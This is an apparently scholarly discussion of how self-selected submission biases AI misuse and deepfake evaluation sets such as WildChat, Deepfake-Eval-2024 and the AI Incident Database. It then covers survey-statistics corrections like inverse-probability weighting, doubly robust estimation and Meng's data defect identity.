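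Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared an expanded version of WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using about 12,000 randomly sampled users and a classifier that sorted conversations by purpose and subject. WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subjects, the divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot users active on 10 days or fewer and 0.19 for those active on 26 days or more. For purposes, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26.

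The difference was large even among people who rarely used either service. In this group, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. Travel was five times as common on Copilot. WildChat also contained many requests that looked automated, with the same template reused with different text. These became so common that Hicke and Tomlinson left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis.

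WildChat resembles a population of heavy users in what people do with the chatbot, even though nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). Many may be experienced users who do most of their chatting elsewhere. The number of single-conversation users is also uncertain, because researchers identify WildChat users by scrambled internet addresses and one person can have several.

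Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. Most of the donated conversations took place before the donors had heard of the study, whereas WildChat's users know from the start that researchers will publish what they type, and may behave differently as a result. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for a sample of WildChat users who met the same minimum level of activity. An evaluation set built from WildChat may therefore contain too few cases in which a harmful request develops over a long exchange.

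Neither comparison collection is a random sample of chatbot users. The donors signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days to qualify. The Copilot logs come from one product's English-language interface in 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson also excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year, to follow people from their first conversation. Copilot's mix of uses was also changing quickly. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of its conversations in six months, mainly because newer users behaved differently.

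Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure misuse, so their study does not show whether WildChat contains too much or too little of it. Free, anonymous access could attract misuse, while knowing that researchers are recording could discourage it. The flagged-turn rates suggest that the attraction is stronger for sexual content, but no comparison with ordinary traffic shows which effect is stronger for other kinds of misuse. The same uncertainty affects attempts to use WildChat prompts to forecast how models will misbehave in use, which a later section discusses.

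### Deepfake-Eval-2024

In the running example, users mostly submit conspicuous misuse, but the users behind Deepfake-Eval-2024 often submitted media that was hard to judge. Most of the dataset's images, videos and audio clips came from TrueMedia.org, a free website that checked media for signs of AI. According to Chandra and colleagues, people often went there when they couldn't easily tell whether something was real. Fewer people would upload a crude face swap, because they could already see it was fake. The website served journalists and fact-checkers from April 2024 and opened to the general public in September. The builders also added posts from the social network X that X users had marked as possibly manipulated.

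If the two kinds of misuse in the running example swapped their submission probabilities, the bias in recall would reverse direction. The feed would hold 400 conspicuous and 1,600 subtle items, and the detector would catch 380 + 640 = 1,020 of them, a recall of 51% compared with its true recall of 67.5%. An evaluator who doesn't know why people submitted items can't tell whether the feed overstates or understates a detector's recall.

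People have a video checked only if they doubt it, so the most convincing fakes may be missing along with the crudest. A cloned voice on a private phone call can't be uploaded unless someone records it.

The builders then kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces, since most detectors look for manipulated faces. They also excluded everything marked "unknown", including face swaps made before 2023, which might not involve AI. Dropping uncertain items removes some of the difficult cases that people had been more likely to submit. If labellers could settle only half of the 1,600 subtle items in the altered example, the set would contain 400 conspicuous and 800 subtle items, and recall would be 58%. The two biases partly cancel in this example, but they may not in a real set.

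Labellers can disagree about whether to call an item "unknown". When the team leader reviewed a random tenth of the data, the disagreements were mostly about whether an item could be labelled at all, not whether it was real or fake. For images, the leader and the original labeller disagreed on 9% of items, always involving the "unknown" category. For audio, 7.9% of labels differed, but only 0.6% were disagreements between real and fake. A different team with the same instructions would probably have produced a somewhat different test set.

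Listening is also sometimes not enough to label audio, because a skilled impersonator can sound just like a cloned voice. When the labellers couldn't trace a clip's source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. This makes the labels agree with commercial detectors more often than they should. The best commercial audio detector was 89% accurate, compared with 78% for the best video detector, and Chandra and colleagues attribute the strong audio results partly to how they labelled the clips.

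Deepfake-Eval-2024 describes its dataset as "directly representative of deepfakes in the wild". It gives three criteria for a representative benchmark: the content is difficult for people to classify, it includes all the popular techniques for making deepfakes, and it is diverse. The last two criteria describe coverage. The set has a good claim to diversity, with media from 88 websites in 52 languages, but its coverage of every common technique is an inference from how the data was collected. The first criterion is a problem because a set chosen for difficulty cannot also have the same mix of easy and hard items as the internet. The dataset could therefore meet all three criteria and still give the wrong recall for deepfakes in general.

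In the best-known result from Deepfake-Eval-2024, open-source detectors scored about 45% to 50% lower in AUC (the area under the ROC curve) than on older benchmarks, and many did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that they fail on the sort of content people ask a fact-checker about, though it doesn't cover the kinds of items the builders removed. A social network that scans every upload would need a different test set to learn how often these detectors fail there. Deepfake-Eval-2024 has no comparison sample of unflagged media, so it is unknown how much the failure rates differ between the two settings.

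### The AI Incident Database

A report in the AI Incident Database has usually passed through a newsroom before anyone submits it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and an entry. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that an AI system was involved. A record has to survive and reach someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to be judged to fit the database's definition of an incident.

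Small differences in the chance of passing each filter compound across filters. If one kind of incident has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, 53% of such incidents enter the database. If another kind has a 60% chance at each, under 5% do. The first kind would look about 11 times as common as the second even if both happened equally often.

Mengesha and colleagues expect harm to have the best chance of inclusion when it is dramatic and affects articulate, English-speaking individuals. Their example is an American chatbot that produces a shocking answer, which spreads online until the company has to respond. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim has the resources to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone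 having named the problem.

The database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights*, and only a small fraction of the incidents in the news reach it. News coverage already favours surprising or controversial events. The database records each report's language, but weighting by language would not help much because there are almost no reports in other languages to weight more heavily.

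By 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit a single report, but a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors. Their interests can shape the data. For example, *From Incidents to Insights* identifies seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and notes that this concentration could reflect the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

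The number of reports about an incident is no better a measure of its importance. A single contributor often collects all of them, and one contributor told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

The number of entries can also differ greatly from the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the 2025 entries, six were about individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three described many cases at once. One of those last three drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users, so a single disclosure by a company can change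 the apparent trend more than all the individual reports together.

No one has a count of all AI incidents to compare with the AI Incident Database. The nearest substitute is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news articles automatically and sorts them with language models. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents when the database listed 1,460, but the difference doesn't show how many incidents the database misses. The monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so it can count one incident several times. It also includes some articles about general patterns or possible weaknesses.

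Both collections depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two sets of sources overlap substantially. Comparing the collections can reveal incidents that only one picked up, but harms that no journalist wrote about, such as those from an unreported credit-scoring model, would be missing from both.

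## Weighting submissions by their chance of being submitted

Inverse-probability weighting counts a submitted item that had a 4% chance of being submitted as 25 items, because it represents itself and, on average, 24 similar items that nobody submitted. Survey researchers developed the method for samples whose selection probabilities they set themselves, as the designer of an audit sample does. The evaluator has to estimate the probabilities for a user-submitted feed, since nobody sets them.

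### The weighted estimate

D. G. Horvitz and D. J. Thompson proposed the basic formula in 1952. For a population of N items,

Horvitz–Thompson estimate = (1/N) × sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the submitted items

Here πᵢ is the submission probability of item i, and yᵢ is whatever the evaluator wants to average, such as 1 for misuse and 0 for a benign item. Item i adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is

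πᵢ × (yᵢ/πᵢ) = yᵢ

That is what it would add if the feed contained the whole population.

The Hájek estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

Hájek estimate = (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ) / (sum of 1/πᵢ)

This makes it a true weighted average, which can't produce a prevalence above 100%. It also needs only relative probabilities, because doubling every πᵢ leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it had the smaller error whenever the model of submission was correct, and they recommend it even to analysts who know N.

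In the running example, the true submission probabilities give these weights:

| Group | Items in the feed | Weight | Weighted items | Weighted items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous misuse | 1,600 | 6.25 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Subtle misuse | 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Benign | 9,800 | 100 | 980,000 | 9,800 |

Weighted recall is 13,500 of 20,000, or 67.5%, which is correct. Prevalence and precision also return to their true values of 2% and 58%.

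An evaluator would have needed labels from outside the feed to learn these probabilities. The 16% for conspicuous misuse is the 1,600 submitted items divided by the 10,000 in the population. The feed supplies the 1,600, but counting the 10,000 requires working out which unsubmitted items are misuse. An evaluator with no labels for those items and no recorded features knows only that 11,800 items out of a million were submitted. The evaluator must therefore give every item the same probability, 1.18%, and the same weight, so recall stays at 84%.

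### Effective sample size

Weighting reduces bias but increases random error, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the approximate size of the simple random sample that would have the same error:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 2,000 misuse items in the example, the weights add up to 20,000 and their squares to 312,500, so the effective sample size is 1,280. The margin of error for recall grows from about 2.1 percentage points to 2.6. The formula for effective sample size is approximate because it ignores any connection between an item's weight and whether the detector flags it.

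The loss is much worse when some probabilities are tiny. If users submitted only 0.4% of subtle misuse, the feed would hold 40 subtle items, each with a weight of 250. The 1,640 misuse items would then have an effective sample size of 156, and catching or missing a single subtle item would change the detector's estimated recall by 1.25 percentage points.

Analysts often cap large weights to avoid this, but capping brings back some of the bias. In the original example, capping the weights at 12.5 raises the effective sample size to 1,800, but the subtle items then count for half as much as they should, and recall comes out at 76.7%.

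### Estimating the submission probabilities

To estimate submission probabilities, an evaluator has to compare the feed with the population. One way is to draw a reference sample, a random sample of the population with recorded features but no labels.

Suppose a platform with a million posts draws 1,000 of them at random and finds 300 videos and 700 text posts. It can estimate that it has about 300,000 videos and 700,000 text posts in total. If the platform's feed holds 9,000 videos and 3,500 text posts, the probability of being submitted is about 3% for a video and 0.5% for a text post.

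With many features, most combinations are too rare to count this way. Chen and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression that predicts submission from all the features together. If they had the features of every item in the population, they would choose the coefficients that maximise the usual log-likelihood:

sum over the feed of ln[πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ)] + sum over the population of ln(1 − πᵢ)

They can't calculate the second sum directly, so they estimate it from the reference sample, weighting each item by the number of population items it represents. In the fitted model, the expected number of submissions equals the actual number for every feature included; for videos, for example, both are 9,000.

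A classifier trained to tell the feed from the reference sample, after the two are pooled, estimates the chance that a pooled item came from the feed, which is not its submission probability. In the platform example, the pool has 9,000 submitted videos and 300 reference videos, so this chance is 97% for videos, and it is 83% for text posts. Using these figures as submission probabilities would give text posts only 1.16 times the weight of videos, when they should get six times.

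Chen and colleagues measured the error in 10,000 simulated samples. The unweighted average was 28% too high, and weights from the pooled classifier still left it 14% to 17% too high. Their own method came within half a percent of the true average when the model was correct. If the reference sample is a simple random one, dividing by the pooled classifier's odds instead of its probability also gives the right relative weights. The odds are 30 for videos and 5 for text posts, a ratio of six.

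An evaluator who knows some population totals can calibrate the weights without a reference sample, by adjusting them until the weighted feed matches those totals. In the most common version, called raking, the evaluator might first scale the weights so that 30% of the weighted items are videos, then rescale them so that each language has the right share. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so the evaluator repeats both until the weights stop changing. A platform could make this possible for outside researchers by publishing its totals by format, language and month.

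### Predicting the labels instead

Evaluators can also predict the missing labels instead of estimating submission probabilities. In this method, called imputation, they train a model on the feed to predict each item's label from its features, apply it to the reference sample and average the predictions. In a variant called sample matching, each reference item takes the label of the most similar item in the feed.

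Suppose 10% of the videos and 2% of the text posts in the platform's feed are misuse. Prevalence in the feed is then 7.8%. Applying the two rates to the reference sample gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Weighting the submissions gives the same answer, because both methods compute the same sum when there is a single feature with two values. With many features, they can give different answers because they depend on different models.

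A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

doubly robust estimate = average prediction in the reference sample + weighted average of (label − prediction) in the feed

The second term uses the feed to correct the predictions. If the prediction model ignores format and gives every post a 7.8% chance of being misuse, but the weights are correct, the second term subtracts the average error of 3.4 percentage points and the estimate returns to 4.4%. If the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 10% for videos and 2% for text posts, the errors average zero within each format, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Apart from chance error, the estimate is right if either the weights or the prediction model is right.

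Chen and colleagues confirmed this in their simulations by leaving an important feature out of one model at a time. Without it, the estimate from prediction alone was about 24% too high, but the doubly robust estimate stayed close to the truth. They did not leave the feature out of both models at once. In a real feed, a feature that nobody recorded is missing from both models, so double robustness gives no protection.

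A sensible margin of error can be hard to calculate when misuse is rare. If estimated prevalence is 1% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops intervals that stay between 0% and 100%, and shows in simulations that they work better for yes-or-no outcomes.

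### The two conditions

All of these methods assume ignorable submission, meaning that among messages with the same recorded features, the label doesn't affect the chance of being submitted. Suppose two people receive voice messages of the same length, in the same language, asking for money. One message is from the recipient's daughter, while the other uses a cloned voice and is submitted after its recipient loses the money. The recorded features don't explain why only the fake was submitted. Weighting then leaves some of the bias in place or can even add to it, as the next section explains.

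The second condition is that every kind of item has some chance of being submitted. *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data* (Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the millions of web addresses that are used only inside a company's network, which outside services such as VirusTotal never receive. Weighting can't correct for a group with no items in the feed. If users never submitted subtle misuse in the running example, even perfect weights for everything else would give a recall of 95%, which is correct only for conspicuous misuse. The evaluator would need another source of subtle items or a narrower target population.

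Curators can also break this condition by discarding files that only a few antivirus engines detected. Those files then have no chance of entering the test set, however many users submit them.

A reference sample can reveal some of these gaps, because it may contain kinds of items that the feed lacks. The pooled classifier that produced bad weights can help detect such differences. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues train one to distinguish labelled data from unlabelled production data. The further its accuracy is above 50%, the more the two sets' features differ. But the test compares only features, so accuracy could be near 50% even if the feed contains far too much misuse.

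Standard margins of error also require submissions to be independent. Coordinated campaigns violate this, as do users who send in the same jailbreak hundreds of times. The real effective sample size can then be much smaller than the one Kish's formula gives.

### When the models are slightly wrong

Weighting can give badly wrong estimates even when submission is ignorable and every item has some chance of being submitted. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey in which about half the people respond. Respondents average 200 on the quantity of interest, while the whole population averages 210. Four characteristics affect both this quantity and the chance of responding, but the analyst sees only distorted versions of them. As a result, the analyst's models of response and outcome are both slightly wrong.

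Both models look reasonable. In one typical sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation among respondents, and each model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from its correct version. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, over 1,000 simulated samples.

| Method | Correct models, 1,000 people | Wrong models, 200 people | Wrong models, 1,000 people |
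|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1.8 | 8.4 | 12.1 |
| Weighting in five groups with similar probabilities | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Prediction only | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubly robust | 1.2 | 13.0 | 157.2 |

When the model was wrong and the sample had 1,000 people, weighting did worse than averaging the respondents, which gave an error of about 10. The error from weighting also grew with the sample, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include someone whose estimated probability of responding is tiny and whose weight is therefore enormous. The doubly robust estimate did worst because it applied the same unstable weights to the errors of a model that was also wrong.

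A few extreme results account for much of these averages. The median error with 1,000 people was 2.8 for weighting and 5.3 for the doubly robust method. Kang and Schafer note that a careful analyst would notice the huge weights and revise the model or cap the weights. They advise against deleting the heavily weighted people, because these people most resemble those who didn't respond. Sorting people into five groups by their estimated probability of responding avoided the worst errors.

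Prediction did well in this simulation partly because the analyst's information explained most of the outcome. As the features become less informative, the predictions approach the plain average of the respondents and have the same bias. Format and language alone are weak predictors of whether a post is misuse, so prediction would probably do worse for an evaluator who has only those features.

A more flexible model of submission can help. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting*, replaced part of the logistic regression with gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees and can capture complicated patterns. They simulated volunteer samples of 1,500 from a population with a true rate of about 17%. When the pattern of volunteering was strongly nonlinear, the typical error was 5.0 percentage points for one standard logistic method and 1.4 for their boosted method.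 When the pattern was simple, the logistic method was slightly better, at 1.5 points against 1.9.

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on real data by treating a US health survey of 20,050 adults as a volunteer sample and a second survey of 19,738 adults as the reference sample. Both surveys were linked to death records, so the researchers could compare the weighted death rates with trusted ones. The boosted weights gave the smallest bias for most outcomes, but estimates of diabetes deaths remained badly biased under every method. The researchers suggest that the models lacked important predictors of these deaths. Similarly, in misuse evaluation, weights that correct the estimate of prevalence may still give the wrong estimate of recall.

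### How much bias weighting removes in practice

Opinion research provides the best evidence on real volunteers, because pollsters can compare online opt-in surveys with high-quality government surveys. In the Pew Research Center report *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018), Mercer, Lau and Kennedy analysed more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from three companies. They tested raking, matching and weighting by estimated probability, alone and in combination, against 24 benchmarks.

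Before weighting, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best method reduced this to about 6 points, removing roughly 30% of the bias. With raking, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews shrank the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to the basic demographic ones removed another 1.4 points of bias on average, while the more complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The political variables helped most on questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points. Weighting on demographics alone reduced that error by 2.9 points, and weighting on both sets of variables reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finance, the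 political variables made the results slightly worse.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying in *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), agreed with most of this but defended complex methods, arguing that they let analysts adjust for more variables. Mercer and colleagues' result doesn't contradict his argument, because they gave every method the same variables and didn't test the multilevel models he favours.

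Weighting also removed only part of the error in other comparisons. Google (2019) evaluated its own survey product and reported that weighting reduced errors by 10%, compared with 24% for Pew's surveys. In The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023), an opt-in sample still differed from a Pew reference survey on volunteering and party affiliation after demographic weighting.

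Chen and colleagues reanalysed an earlier set of 9,301 opt-in interviews from Pew and found that the choice of variables mattered. With basic demographic variables, their weighted, predicted and doubly robust estimates nearly agreed. When they added a variable for volunteer work from a government survey, the estimated shares of people active in school groups and service organisations fell sharply. The earlier agreement did not guarantee that the estimates were right, because all three methods had lacked this variable.

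Like basic demographics in a survey, file type and language are easy to record but only loosely connected with why people submit things. Better features for predicting submission include how many people saw an item, whether anyone had complained about its source, and a detector's suspicion score for it. The evaluator can compute that score for every item in the reference sample without any extra labelling.

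Evidence from security data is less direct. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues trained malware classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. A classifier trained and tested on the UCSB-Packed dataset had an F-score of 0.986, but one trained on Ember and tested on UCSB-Packed scored 0.725. They raised this to 0.938 by using a model to predict labels for unlabelled UCSB-Packed files, then retraining on the most confident predictions.

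They rejected reweighting for this purpose because they thought its usefulness "drops off steeply" as the two datasets diverge. They didn't test it, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have done. They also wanted to train a better classifier, whereas an evaluator wants to measure an existing one. Still, their reasoning fits the way the effective sample size falls when the feed contains very few of the items that are common in use.

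### The dispute over non-probability samples

Survey statisticians disagree about how far to trust samples whose members selected themselves. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes two task forces of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that made much of the case for scepticism. The first concluded in 2010 that "nonprobability samples are generally less accurate than probability samples". The second accepted in 2013 that opt-in samples had often done well in election polling, but found the evidence less clear for other subjects and for surveys that measure many things at once. It also said that the methods had improved considerably, which limits what older comparisons can show.

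Defenders reply that random samples of people have become partly self-selected too, because so many of those invited refuse to take part. The 2013 task force itself concluded that inference from any survey requires some modelling assumptions. Douglas Rivers of YouGov, which sells opt-in surveys, made a similar point in 2016 about a Pew study that compared nine opt-in samples with Pew's own randomly recruited panel. He praised the study's design but called the panel a "so-called" probability panel. An opt-in sample whose weighting included internet use and political variables had the lowest average bias in the study.

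Both sides can therefore point to real results, and they agree that using a self-selected sample requires good information about why people joined. They disagree about how often that information is available. Pollsters can check their adjustments against decades of government benchmarks, but builders of misuse evaluation sets rarely have any benchmarks.

The argument from refusals is weaker for misuse data because a platform can draw stored posts at random without asking anyone's permission, although deleted and encrypted material may be unavailable. A stronger argument for using a feed is that finding rare misuse in a random sample takes so much labelling.

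## Why weighting fails when submission depends on the unknown label

The weights in the previous section come from recorded features such as format and language, so items with the same features get the same weight. Weighting can therefore change how much each group of items counts, but not the proportion of misuse within a group. If users submit misuse more readily than benign items with the same features, misuse will be overrepresented within the group, and weighting won't correct this.

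### The odds inside a group

Take all the items that share the same recorded features. If M of them are misuse and B are benign, and users submit misuse with probability p and benign items with probability q, the feed receives about M × p misuse items and B × q benign ones. So

odds of misuse in the feed = (M × p) / (B × q) = true odds × selection ratio

Weighting multiplies both counts by the same weight w, which cancels:

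weighted odds = (w × M × p) / (w × B × q) = true odds × selection ratio

Suppose the items in the running example come in two languages, and language is the only recorded feature. Misuse is three times as common in one language as in the other. In both languages, users submit 10% of misuse items and 1% of benign items.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the population | 500,000 | 500,000 |
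| Misuse in the population | 5,000 (1%) | 15,000 (3%) |
| Misuse in the feed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Benign items in the feed | 4,950 | 4,850 |
| Misuse as a share of the feed | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| Weight of each submitted item | 91.7 | 78.7 |

The true odds of misuse, 1:99 in language A and 3:97 in language B, become 10:99 and 30:97 in the feed. The unweighted estimate of prevalence is 16.9%. Weighting each language as half of the total gives the average of 9.2% and 23.6%, or 16.4%, while the true prevalence is 2%. The weights corrected only the share of language B, which makes up 54% of the feed and half of the population. If conspicuous items are half of the misuse in each language, weighting also leaves the detector's recall at 84% and its precision at 94%.

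An evaluator who knew the selection ratio was 10 could recover the true rates by dividing the odds in each language by 10. A later section shows what follows from assuming a range for the ratio.

Predicting the labels fails in the same way. A model trained on the feed learns rates of 9.2% and 23.6%, and applying them to a reference sample gives 16.4% again. The doubly robust estimate fails even with perfect predictions. With the true rates of 1% and 3%, the average prediction in the reference sample is 2%, but the correction term adds the weighted average error of those predictions in the feed, which is 14.4 percentage points, and brings the estimate back to 16.4%. *A Semiparametric Model Approach to Data Integration under Missing Not at Random* (Lee, Morikawa and Kim, 2026) states the general rule that when selection depends on the outcome, a correct model of the outcome does not protect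 against a wrong model of selection.

In the logistic model that Lee and colleagues use, the odds that an unsubmitted item is misuse are a constant times the odds for a submitted item with the same features. In the running example, the odds of submission are 11 times as high for misuse as for benign items, so the constant is 1/11. The odds of misuse are 2,000 to 9,800 among the submitted items and 18,000 to 970,200 among the rest.

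### Two populations that produce the same feed

Nothing in the feed reveals the problem. As the first section noted, the same 11,800 items could have come from a population with far more misuse and even submission:

| | Biased submission | Even submission |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the population | 20,000 (2%) | 169,492 (16.9%) |
| Benign items in the population | 980,000 | 830,508 |
| Submission probability of misuse | 10% | 1.18% |
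| Submission probability of benign items | 1% | 1.18% |
| Misuse in the feed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Benign items in the feed | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The two feeds can match in their mix of misuse as well as in their totals. If four fifths of the misuse in the even-submission population is conspicuous, its feed also holds 1,600 conspicuous and 400 subtle items. Any statistic calculated from the feed is then the same for both populations, so no test on the feed can tell them apart.

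A reference sample rules out some alternative populations but not all. If the submission rate were uniform across the whole population, language B would have to make up 54% of it, as it does in the feed. A reference sample would show 50% and exclude that possibility. But the rate could still be uniform within each language. Suppose 9.2% of items in language A and 23.6% of items in language B are misuse, and the submission rates are 1.09% for all items in A and 1.27% for all items in B. This population matches both the feed and the reference sample, and its prevalence is 16.4%, the same as the weighted estimate. Weighting gives the right answer for the population in which submission was ignorable, whether or not the feed came from that population.

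Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved a general form of this result. For any model in which missingness depends on the missing values, they construct another that fits the observed data equally well but has no such dependence. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing values. A statistical test can still favour one over the other within a chosen family of models, but we cannot tell from the data whether that family was the right one.

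Solving this problem requires knowledge from outside the data. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that nobody can recover the quantities of interest from this kind of data without assumptions. In *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) list three possible sources of assumptions for testing whether data are missing at random: the distribution of the complete data, the process that causes missing values, or extra variables related to one but not the other.

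This undermines the common practice of checking weights by comparing the weighted feed with the population on the recorded features. In the language example, the weighted feed is half language A and half language B, which matches the population exactly, but it would match just as well if the true prevalence were 16.4%. A good match on recorded features shows that the weights balanced those features as intended, and is no evidence about the label.

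### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how much damage this kind of selection does. The error in an unweighted average is the product of three terms:

error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The *data defect correlation* is the correlation, across the whole population, between an item's value (here its label, 1 for misuse and 0 for benign) and whether it was submitted. The middle term measures the quantity of data, where f is the share of the population in the feed. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the label in the population, which measures how hard the problem is. If every item had the same label, one item would be enough to determine the misuse rate. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the items were chosen, as long as the recorded values are correct.

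In the running example, f is 1.18% and σ is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. The correlation is about 0.117, so

error = 0.1167 × 9.15 × 0.14 = 0.149

That is the gap between 16.9% and 2%. A correlation of 0.12 would strike most people as weak. But a simple random sample with the same error would have a size of

σ² / error² = 0.0196 / 0.0223 = 0.88

So an estimate of prevalence from 11,800 submissions is about as accurate as one from a single random draw. Labelling one random item would give an estimate of either 0% or 100%, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 14 percentage points.

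The feed does a little better on recall. Its 2,000 misuse items overstate recall by 16.5 points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of eight misuse items. An evaluator could expect to find eight by labelling 400 random items from the population. Kish's formula gave an effective sample size of 1,280 for the same 2,000 items because it ignores any bias that remains after weighting.

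Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election. A large online survey implied a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With a correlation of that size, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. The correlation in the running example is more than 20 times as strong.

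Ordinary margins of error don't account for this bias. The usual 95% interval for prevalence in the example runs from 16.3% to 17.6%. If users became twice as likely to submit each item, the interval would narrow to between 16.5% and 17.4% but would still be centered on the same wrong estimate. Meng calls this false confidence from larger datasets the Big Data Paradox.

The correlation can't be estimated from the feed, because the feed contains no unsubmitted cases for comparison. It also doesn't carry over well from one feed to another. Doubling every submission probability in the example raises the correlation from 0.117 to 0.166, although the feed's bias stays the same. For a feed of suspected misuse, the selection ratio is probably the better measure, since it describes how users treat the two classes and does not change with the overall volume of submissions.

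The weighted version of the identity uses the correlation between the label and each item's weight, with unsubmitted items given a weight of zero. Weighting reduces the error if it shrinks that correlation enough. If the correlation stays the same, unequal weights make the error larger. In a feed the size of the one in the example, weights whose standard deviation equals their mean would then increase the error by 42%.

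### Large vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely calculate a data defect correlation, because doing so requires the true value for the whole population. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

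The largest survey, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021, it overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios–Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses overestimated it by 4.2 points, and its margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. By May, the Census survey's effective sample size was less than 1% of its actual size.

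All three surveys used weights. Delphi–Facebook weighted on age and gender but not on education or race. This explains some of its error, because people with degrees were overrepresented and more likely to be vaccinated. The Census survey did weight on education and race. In a March wave, weighting raised the share of respondents with no more than a high school education from 14% to 39%, the same as in the population. The survey's vaccination estimates were still far off. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political allegiance and living in a rural area, which neither survey's weights included, may account for some of the remaining gap.

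The Axios–Ipsos poll seems to have done better mainly because it drew people at random from postal addresses and gave internet access to those who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its waves using only age and gender, the poll overestimated uptake by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook overestimated it by 11 in the same period. The poll's small size was not what helped, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys they examined missed the CDC figure.

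The Facebook survey did worse in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found an average error of 37 points from about 25,000 responses a week, which gave a median effective sample size of 2. The weighted sample was 66% male, compared with 52% of adults, even though gender was one of the features used for weighting. Yang and colleagues think one reason is that Facebook took gender from users' profiles, which often differed from what respondents said about themselves. A platform that guesses a post's language or a user's country could have the same problem.

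A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week weighted its sample by age, gender, education, income, social group and rural residence. The weighted sample closely matched the census on the features compared, but its estimates were still 14 points too high on average, and its median effective sample size was 9.

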